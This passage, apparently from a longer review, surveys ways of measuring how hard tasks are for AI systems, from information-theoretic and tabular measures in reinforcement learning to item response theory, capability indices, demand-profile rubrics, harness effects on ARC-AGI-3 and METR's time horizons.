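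Suppose half the networks always score 100 and the other half always score 0. The first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so PIC is 1 bit, and a learner can easily tell good networks from bad ones. If every network scores 100 or 0 depending on a coin toss, both terms are 1 bit and PIC is 0. A high PIC is meant to indicate an easy task, because it means that the system's behaviour controls its reward.

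But PIC makes no distinction between good and bad rewards. Half the networks could always score 1 and the other half 0 on a task where success means 100, and PIC would still be 1 bit. *Policy-optimal information capacity*, or POIC, tries to correct this:

POIC = *H*(*O*) − E[*H*(*O* | *θ*)]

Here *O* is 1 if the system behaved optimally in the episode and 0 if it didn't. An episode with reward *r* counts as optimal with probability exp((*r* − *r*ₘₐₓ)/*η*), where *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible reward and *η* sets how quickly the probability drops as the reward falls below *r*ₘₐₓ. Furuta and colleagues chose the *η* that gave each task its highest POIC, so "optimal" can be stricter in one task than in another. They also needed to know *r*ₘₐₓ. The rules of the pole task determine it, but for a simulated animal rewarded for running fast, people may learn it only by training good runners.

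To test the scores, Furuta and colleagues estimated how easy twelve standard control tasks were from the average results of many learning algorithms. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with these estimates, against 0.37 for the variance of the random policies' rewards. PIC did worse than POIC. This was encouraging, but with only twelve tasks, POIC's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

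Furuta and colleagues also calculated how easy each task was for random search, and found a correlation of only 0.14 with how easy it was for the learning algorithms. The difficulty rankings for two reasonable kinds of learner were therefore nearly unrelated, even on ordinary tasks with none of the strange problems that the no-free-lunch theorems include.

### Six tasks for a robot arm

The twelve tasks had little in common, so nobody could say beforehand how a good measure should rank them. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, instead built six closely related tasks with a known order. In each, a simulated arm had to move its tip to a target. The three arms were a single-joint arm 1 metre long, a single-joint arm 1.65 metres long, and a two-joint arm also 1.65 metres long in total.

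Each arm had two versions of the reward. In the *dense* version, the arm lost points at every step according to its distance from the target and the force of its action, so a move in the right direction usually improved the reward immediately. In the *sparse* version, it lost a point at every step unless its tip was within 5 centimetres of the target. Robotics gives good reasons to expect that two joints are harder to control than one, and that a longer arm is harder to place because the same error in the joint's angle moves the tip further. Earlier work on reinforcement learning suggests that sparse rewards are harder to learn from than dense ones.

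Nkhumise and colleagues first checked this order by training a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, on all six tasks. With dense rewards, it learned fastest with the short arm, then the long one-joint arm, then the two-joint arm. With sparse rewards, it learned more slowly and solved the two-joint task only when combined with hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats a place the arm happened to reach as if it had been the target. Even then, it took far longer than with one joint.

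They then ran 10,000 random policies on each task. The POIC values are in thousandths, and higher values are supposed to mean easier tasks.

| Reward | Arm | PIC | POIC (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One joint, 1 m | 4.005 | 2.628 |
| Dense | One joint, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 4.105 |
| Dense | Two joints, 1.65 m | 4.200 | 0.725 |
| Sparse | One joint, 1 m | 0.085 | 1.958 |
| Sparse | One joint, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 1.197 |
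| Sparse | Two joints, 1.65 m | 0.046 | 0.946 |

With dense rewards, PIC ranked the three arms in reverse order of difficulty. POIC correctly rated the two-joint arm hardest but rated the long one-joint arm easier than the short one. POIC also rated the two-joint task easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, although soft actor-critic learned the dense version and failed at the sparse one without help. Both measures ranked the sparse-reward tasks correctly relative to each other.

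The PIC values for dense rewards differ by less than 5 per cent, but the gaps are several times larger than the reported uncertainty, so noise from the choice of random policies doesn't by itself explain the wrong order. Nkhumise and colleagues got the same results with other networks and other ways of drawing the weights.

They suggest two causes. First, good policies for these tasks are rare, so random weights nearly always produce poor ones, and the scores reflect only differences among bad policies. Second, a learner moves towards better policies as it trains, whereas random guessing keeps sampling from the same region. Neither measure accounts for how hard the environment is to explore. These explanations are plausible, but they don't show why PIC failed with dense rewards and not with sparse ones, where good policies should be at least as rare.

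The way researchers estimate PIC may be part of the answer. Nkhumise and colleagues sorted the rewards into 100,000 bins but ran each policy for only 500 episodes. One policy's rewards can fall into at most 500 bins, which keeps the second term of the formula low, while the pooled rewards of all 10,000 policies can fall into far more. With natural logarithms, this could produce a PIC of up to 5.3 even if the weights had no effect on the reward. The problem can affect dense rewards because they can take almost any value. Sparse rewards are whole numbers from −50 to 0, so 500 episodes are enough to estimate how often each occurs. Furuta and colleagues mention that the estimate has some error when rewards are continuous.

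Nkhumise and colleagues propose three repairs and acknowledge a drawback of each. Researchers could build useful movements into the random policies, but the result would depend on which movements they chose. They could repeat the measurement at intervals during training, but the result would then depend on the learning algorithm. They could also measure how far random policies are from the best one, but this requires someone to have solved the task already.

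The plots from random weight guessing did somewhat better. They showed that the two-joint arm was harder than the long one-joint arm, and that it was harder with sparse rewards than with dense ones, but they didn't show which of the one-joint arms was harder.

### Measures that need a complete table

If an environment is small enough, a computer can list every state and action in a table, and researchers can calculate its hardness exactly. One such measure is the *diameter*:

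*D* = max over *s*, *s*′ of (min over *π* of E[steps from *s* to *s*′ under *π*])

The diameter of an environment is the expected number of steps from one state to another under the best policy *π* for getting there, taken for the pair of states where this number is largest. It measures how hard the environment is to explore, but does not depend on rewards.

Another measure uses the *suboptimality gap*, Δ(*s*, *a*) = *V**(*s*) − *Q**(*s*, *a*). *V**(*s*) is the expected total reward from state *s* if the system acts perfectly, and *Q**(*s*, *a*) is the expected total if it takes action *a* first and acts perfectly afterwards. If the best action is worth 10 points and the alternative 9.9, the gap is 0.1 and a learner needs many trials to tell them apart. Researchers add up 1/Δ over the suboptimal actions, so the 9.9-point action adds 10 to the sum, while a 5-point action would add 0.2.

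In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, Conserva and Rauber (2022) found a clear relation between two measures of this kind and the performance of four learners that don't use tables. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a measure that would explain when widely used algorithms succeed. They built complete tables for 155 environments, mostly shortened video games, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

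Researchers studied 155 environments and calculated, for each action, the total reward that would follow if the system took it and then acted at random. In 104 of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest total was the best possible policy. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

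Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure by defining a simple search. At each step, the search tries every sequence of the next *k* actions, follows each with *m* random continuations, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average. With *A* actions and episodes of *T* steps, the search takes *T*²*A*ᵏ*m* steps in total, which is the same as *T*²*A*ᴴ if

*H* = *k* + log_*A*(*m*)

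The *effective horizon* is the smallest *H* with which this search finds an optimal policy at least half the time. With four actions, looking one step ahead with 64 random continuations gives *H* = 1 + 3 = 4. If only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, *H* is about as large as *T*, because random continuations almost never find it. If each correct action earns a point, *H* stays small even in long episodes. In the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, *H* is at most 10.2. Worst-case theory allows for more than 10²⁵ steps of learning there, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

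Across the environments that each algorithm solved, predictions based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number needed by DQN, another standard algorithm. Predictions based on the number of states had correlations of only 0.26 and 0.31. The two algorithms' results had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results did.

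Calculating the effective horizon, however, in effect requires solving the task. The definition depends on whether the search found an optimal policy, and the formula that Laidlaw and colleagues use to bound *H* contains the optimal values. Calculating the suboptimality gaps also requires those values. The diameter doesn't depend on the reward, but calculating it requires the full table of states and a solution for getting from each state to every other. Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't build the tables for full-length Atari games and had to run the search instead.

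### The same game as a picture or a list

In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) tested the diameter, the suboptimality gaps and the effective horizon together. Their software, Pharos, can present the same environment to a learner as an image or as a list of numbers that fully describes the state. They trained DQN on many versions of four games and measured its regret, the reward it lost compared with perfect play. Two of the games, a simple grid and a frozen lake with holes to avoid, have fewer than 100 states. The others, versions of Freeway and the brick-breaking game Breakout, have millions.

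A single statistical model that included all three measures, the type of game and the type of input accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation in regret. Separate models accounted for about 60 per cent when DQN received lists of numbers and 30 per cent when it received images. Models for individual games accounted for between 42 per cent, for the simple grid, and 96 per cent, for the frozen lake, but no measure mattered consistently across games. In Freeway, only the type of input was a significant predictor.

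The single model was a rather severe test, because images made learning harder on the simple grid but easier in Freeway and Breakout, and one coefficient for the type of input can't represent both effects. The separate models also have more coefficients in total, so they would fit somewhat better in any case. Even so, the results show that the way a system reads its surroundings affects how hard the task is, as with the underwater vehicle, and that all three measures miss this important effect. Their values are the same for the image and the list, since the states, actions and rewards haven't changed, but the learner's results can be very different.

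These measures mostly concern how much training a system needs, not how often it will fail once trained. Soft actor-critic with hindsight replay started slowly on the hardest robot-arm task but eventually learned it. A team buying a trained arm needs to know how often it will miss the target, and they can't work that out from the slow start.

### Predicting difficulty without a trial run

Researchers working with language-model agents are still looking for a measure of difficulty they can calculate beforehand. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) argues that a model's pass rate reflects that model's particular weaknesses, not the difficulty of the environment. It proposes a model-independent estimate, in which an AI research agent searches the web for background on the task. This estimate could avoid the quirks of one model's training, but it would still depend on what people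 have written about similar tasks and on the agent that reads it.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict difficulty on 17 benchmarks, including coding, mathematics and web navigation. One useful signal was token-level entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about each next token. They also found that AUC, a common score for such predictions, can be high even when the predictions are far off, because it measures only whether a method ranks tasks correctly. A method that predicts success rates of 90 and 80 per cent for two tasks ranks them correctly even if the true rates are 50 and 10 per cent. A team relying on those predictions would expect the second task to succeed, though it usually fails. When predicted and observed difficulty differ widely, the cause is sometimes a fault in the test, such as an impossible task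 or one whose answer was in the training data.

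## Difficulty inferred from which systems succeed

Exam writers also find it hard to judge a question's difficulty by reading it. Testing organisations therefore try new questions on many people and work out the difficulty from who gets them right. AI researchers now do the same with models.

### Item response theory

*Item response theory* is a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same results. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker with ability *θ* gets a question right is

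*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The two parameters are the question's difficulty *b* and its slope *a*. A test-taker whose ability equals *b* answers correctly half the time, and *a* determines how fast the probability of a correct answer changes as ability rises above or falls below *b*.

Suppose earlier tests put system A's ability at 0 and system B's at 2. Each tries a new task 100 times, and A succeeds 27 times while B succeeds 73 times. A difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1 fit both results, because the formula then gives 27 per cent for A and 73 per cent for B. In practice, researchers start without knowing any of the abilities, difficulties or slopes, so a computer adjusts them all together until the predicted probabilities fit the results as well as possible. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction.

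Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, gives an example of why slopes matter. Two tests have the same difficulty on its scale, 145.4, but WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, the current name of Chollet's puzzle test, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent, respectively. ARC-AGI is therefore the harder test for the weaker model but the easier one for the stronger model.

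Difficulty in this sense can't be calculated until some system has tried the task. If A and B both fail all 100 times, we can conclude only that the difficulty is high, since values of 8 and 80 fit the results almost equally well. A team about to put its system in a new setting has no results from that setting, so the method fails the second requirement, that people can compute the measure beforehand. The method works better for predicting a new model's results on tests of known difficulty, since its results on a few of them are enough to estimate the rest.

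*Agent psychometrics* (2026) tries to predict how difficult untried tasks will be for coding agents, using tasks that already have results. It concludes that difficulty has to be measured differently for these agents than for question-and-answer tests, where the wording of the problem often conveys all of the difficulty. The predictions still need results on some of the tasks, so they are most useful for extending an existing test.

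### Systems that fail at different tasks

Item response theory also assumes that one number can describe a system's ability. Suppose system A reliably solves task X but not Y, and system B reliably solves Y but not X. Then no single ordering of the tasks by difficulty predicts both systems' results.

Different slopes allow the order of two tasks to change with ability, as with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, but they don't remove the problem. The formula still gives a more able system a better chance on every task. If A does better than B on X, A must have the higher ability, so it should also do better on Y.

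A single crossing may be luck, though. If two systems each have a 50 per cent chance on two tasks and try each task once, their results will cross one time in eight. Researchers have to repeat the test to find out whether a crossing is real.

In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 294 questions to 14 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions covered seven types of task, such as coding and mathematics, in English, Korean and Hindi. Lee ran the whole test twice with identical settings and, because 5.37 per cent of the results changed, counted a question as solved only if the model got it right both times. The best model solved 245 questions. Of the 49 it missed, 29 were solved by at least one other model. Any model that solved one of those 29 must have missed a question the best model solved, because it solved no more questions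 in total. Which of those two questions counts as harder therefore depends on the model.

The 29 questions are about one in ten of the 294, although the best model may have got some of them right once. Most of the crossings followed the type of task. Using one fixed model for each type would have gained 21 of the 29, and choosing by language as well would have gained two more. Lee picked those models using the same 294 questions, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. Which model was best also depended on how the results were scored or divided, and five different models came first across ten ways of doing so.

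Larger figures exist, but they reflect luck as well as skill. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compares four models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Choosing the right model for each question would beat the best single model by 27.8 percentage points. But if four models guessed independently at random, each would score about 25 per cent, and at least one would be right on about 68 per cent of the questions. Choosing the right model for each question would then beat any single model by about 43 points, even though the models had the same ability.

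*The Routing Plateau* (2026) studies routers, programs that choose a model for each question. On five benchmarks, choosing perfectly for every question would have scored 11 to 30 points higher than the best router. The gap was only 3 to 6 points on questions that at least half the models got right, so it comes mostly from the harder questions. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) reports that routers often fail to pick a model with the right answer when only one or a few have it, and *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) finds no reliable way to tell from a question which model to send it to.

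### One scale for models and tests

Despite the crossings, a single scale describes average scores quite well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. The model's score replaces the probability of success, its capability replaces *θ*, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The oldest models were never tested on the newest benchmarks, but models from the years between were tested on some old and some new ones, and these overlaps make it possible to place all the benchmarks on one scale.

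The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, to 0. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch's *Capabilities Index* uses the same approach but rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. By mid-2026, the index combined 41 benchmarks.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on average. The capabilities also track METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. Epoch separately found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

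These figures are averages, so they are compatible with many crossings. Two models that both score 80 per cent on a test of 100 questions may fail completely different sets of 20. The correlations are also higher when the models come from a wide range of dates, as Epoch warns. Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, would score higher than GPT-2 XL, from 2019, on almost any test, but a team usually has to choose between models released within a few months of each other.

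The share of variation that a single dimension explains also depends on which tests are included. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that one component accounts for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. With 156 models and ten benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75 per cent. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses the wider collection behind the index, the share is about half. The three analyses differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a small set of familiar tests makes ability look more uniform than it is. The number of dimensions is also uncertain. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) notes that it depends as much on the rule researchers use to decide which dimensions to keep as on the data.

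Epoch's second component was only borderline statistically significant, but it was interpretable. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their own formula. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Several Gemini models did the reverse.

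For a team facing a new situation, the cause of the single dimension matters more than its size. According to Epoch, models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may be working separately on every skill that customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. A high score on the index would be good evidence about an unfamiliar task in the first case, but little evidence in the second if no developer had worked on that task. Epoch leans slightly towards the second explanation because it sees Claudiness as weak evidence that effort on coding did not automatically make the models exceptional at mathematics.

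The index is also designed to average difficulty over a whole benchmark, so it doesn't measure the difficulty of a particular street or hospital ward, or even of a particular question. Many of the scores come from outside sources that ran different models with different harnesses. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet and failures alone don't show how difficult a benchmark is.

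### Rating what each question demands

A rival approach rates a question before any system has tried it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 scales:

- eleven for cognitive demands, including attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds;
- five for knowledge, covering the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and everyday life;
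- one for *atypicality*, or how unlikely it is that the question has appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests;
- one for *volume*, based on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and groups levels 5 and above together. A further measure, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

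GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, judged on questions where no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and averaged 62 per cent on the questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40 per cent, but the ability would remain at 4.3. Unlike an ability from item response theory, it would also stay the same if more models were tested.

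Comparing a model's ability profile with a question's demand profile can explain a failure. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low, even though it has more than enough on the other three. Profiles can also represent crossings, where each of two models solves questions that the other fails. This may happen when one model is strong in logic and weak in chemistry and the other is a chemistry specialist.

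To test how well the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor used a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the model's probability of success. The models ranged from Babbage-002, which got 10 per cent of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84 per cent. They included GPT-4o, five Llama models and four small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

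| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

AUROC, which Krsteski and Meyer called AUC, is the probability that the predictor gives a higher value to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't measure calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

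On familiar tasks, a Llama model that the researchers trained on the questions' text predicted just as well as the demand levels. On new tasks its AUROC fell to 0.79, and on new benchmarks it fell much further behind the demand levels. Part of the 0.84 on familiar tasks may come from recognising which test a question belongs to, so the figures for new tasks and benchmarks are more informative. The decline on new benchmarks was concentrated in predictions for reasoning models, which developers have since favoured.

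Of the candidates so far, demand profiles come closest to meeting the five requirements. A program can compute the ratings before a system tries the task, the same scales apply to chemistry and law exams, and each predictor belongs to a named model. For most of the demands, success also tends to fall as the demand rises. But the first version covers only written questions, so it does poorly on the requirement to apply to any situation. A rating of a question's text would not reflect the noise in an underwater vehicle's depth gauge, or a shop's website changing during a purchase. The team also has to run its model on the rated questions first, which takes more work than looking up a number.

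*Nature* published the work in April 2026. In a later essay, the researchers, who call themselves the ADeLe Team, criticised Epoch's index because its scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. They give a good reason to distrust dimensions that come only from comparing models. An ability that every current model has, or that none has, explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis won't find it even if every task needs it.

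Their own scales are less informative at the top, however. o1 already answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, which left few failures to show what stops a strong model, and the models of 2026 are much stronger. The ADeLe Team accept this and call for new versions. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies capability profiles to office work, and its battery of 19,535 questions has a similar limit. None of the questions reaches level 5 on any dimension, and few reach level 4. Every question requires language, but 97 per cent require it only at levels 1 or 2, so it is unclear whether such a battery can measure a model's language ability at all.

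Another follow-up, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), converts the demand levels into the share of the world's population that would succeed. That would let a team compare a model with people on the same questions, provided that similar things are hard for both.

### Questions that are hard for people

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), an earlier *Nature* paper by some of the same researchers, examined whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for language models. It compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Success fell as the questions got harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But even the largest models made mistakes on easy questions, so users could not trust them completely at any level of human difficulty. The later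 models in each family also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead.

Those models are now several generations old, but newer work finds a similar mix of agreement and exceptions. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorts 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three people solved each one. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 18 per cent of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed and 47 per cent of those that all three got right. The pattern was less regular for smaller models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that people missed. The researchers examined those 43 by hand and found no single explanation.

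Three judgments measure human difficulty only roughly. If half of all people can solve a puzzle, three people will all miss it one time in eight, so some of the 43 puzzles were probably not very hard. Even so, anyone who used those judgments to predict where GPT-5.6 Sol would fail would have been wrong about most of the hardest group.

Models are also bad at predicting what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how difficult students would find exam questions correlated at only 0.34 with the real difficulty. The older GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.44. The models' estimates matched each other more closely than they matched the students' results, and strong models tended to overestimate what students could do.

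Models still contain information about human difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) examined 60 models with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the numbers inside a model as it processes a question. For problems from American mathematics competitions, the probes' estimates had a correlation of about 0.88 with human difficulty ratings. The probes were much worse at estimating difficulty based on the success of language models. As one small model improved through further training, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate, while the probe for model difficulty became less accurate. A likely reason is that human difficulty stays fixed while difficulty for models changes with each generation, although one small model is weak evidence for that.

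### One model, two harnesses

People and models performed very differently on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and learn the rules. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve every game. It had tested the games on about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness.

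In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that much of the difficulty came from that harness. It described a game in which no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

In September ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The headline scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. These scores came from different reasoning settings, but the full results allow a closer comparison.

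| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the maximum reasoning setting, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points. With reasoning set to none, Astra still did far better with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum reasoning without it. The runs with the Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. The games were identical, so a measure computed from them alone could not show the difference, as with the underwater vehicle.

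Item response theory can record the change but can't show whether ability or difficulty changed, because its formula contains only the difference between the two. Raising ability by 3 has the same effect as lowering difficulty by 3. Since a system includes its harness, it makes more sense to treat Astra with the Provider Adapter as a different, more able system. A difficulty value for "GPT-6 Astra" has no clear meaning without a named harness.

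*Agent psychometrics* finds that a coding agent's ability is roughly the model's ability plus the harness's ability, with no extra term for how well the two suit each other. If that held generally, researchers could measure each harness once and add its ability to any model's, instead of testing every combination. This is hard to check on ARC-AGI-3, because scores so close to 100 per cent hide any differences, and the Provider Adapter relies on features that each company designs for its own models.

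ARC Prize now reports scores from both the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness, and uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness.

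## Human working time as a yardstick

Item response theory places tasks on a scale with an arbitrary zero, so a difficulty of 145 means little to somebody planning a project. Hours are easier to understand, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) ranks tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. Most of the researchers worked at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent.

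A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current figures.

### From stopwatch to horizon

The method has five steps:

1. Hire people with the relevant skills, give them the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and time them.
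2. Discard the failed attempts and take the geometric mean of the successful times. This is the task's length.
3. Run the system several times on each task and record each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the system's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Suppose three programmers finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after five. The task counts as two hours long, which is the geometric mean of the three finishing times (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). The fourth programmer's time is left out. The ordinary average of the three times would be 2 hours 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues use the geometric mean because people's times tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicts the models' results better.

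The curve for the system's success rate *p* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. If a model completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks, a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1 fit all three results. The model's 80 per cent horizon is then 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. In the original study, the 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones.

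This is nearly the formula from item response theory, except that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and the slope varies by system instead of by question. A model's horizon therefore doesn't depend on which other models took the test. A team can also know a task's length before any system tries it, which meets the second requirement, although somebody has to do the task first or estimate how long it would take.

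The original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the shortest, people picked the right file from a list in a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster took eight hours. For HCAST, the largest set, the researchers used 286 successful human attempts out of about 460. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

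When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the people, their horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task they could finish. That is probably right, but it makes it hard to compare a model's horizon directly with a person's.

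### Horizons and doubling times

In January 2026 METR released a second version of the suite, with 228 tasks. The first four rows of the table come from that release. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter, so the January figures for the newer models are somewhat too high. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

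| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

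The horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Some of that acceleration depends on the choice of tasks. On the old task suite, the horizon doubled every 165 days from 2023 and every 109 days from 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, so the estimated growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is faster.

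Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. Most of the people METR timed had attended leading universities, and they averaged about five years' experience. This is a good reason to distrust any single horizon, but it matters less for the trend. Task lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000, so getting all of them wrong by a factor of two would shift every model's horizon but not change the doubling time. An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, points out that most long tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in estimating those times could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

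### Why the scale stops at about 16 hours

In May 2026 METR published a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To locate a horizon, the researchers need some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions.

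When a model completes many of the longest tasks, the data don't show where its success rate drops to 50 per cent. The estimate then depends on the shape of the fitted curve, which even results on the shortest tasks affect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the curve shallower, which moves the 50 per cent point to longer tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

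A handful of tasks can have as much influence. Without the tasks METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done unusually well on five public machine-learning research tasks. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

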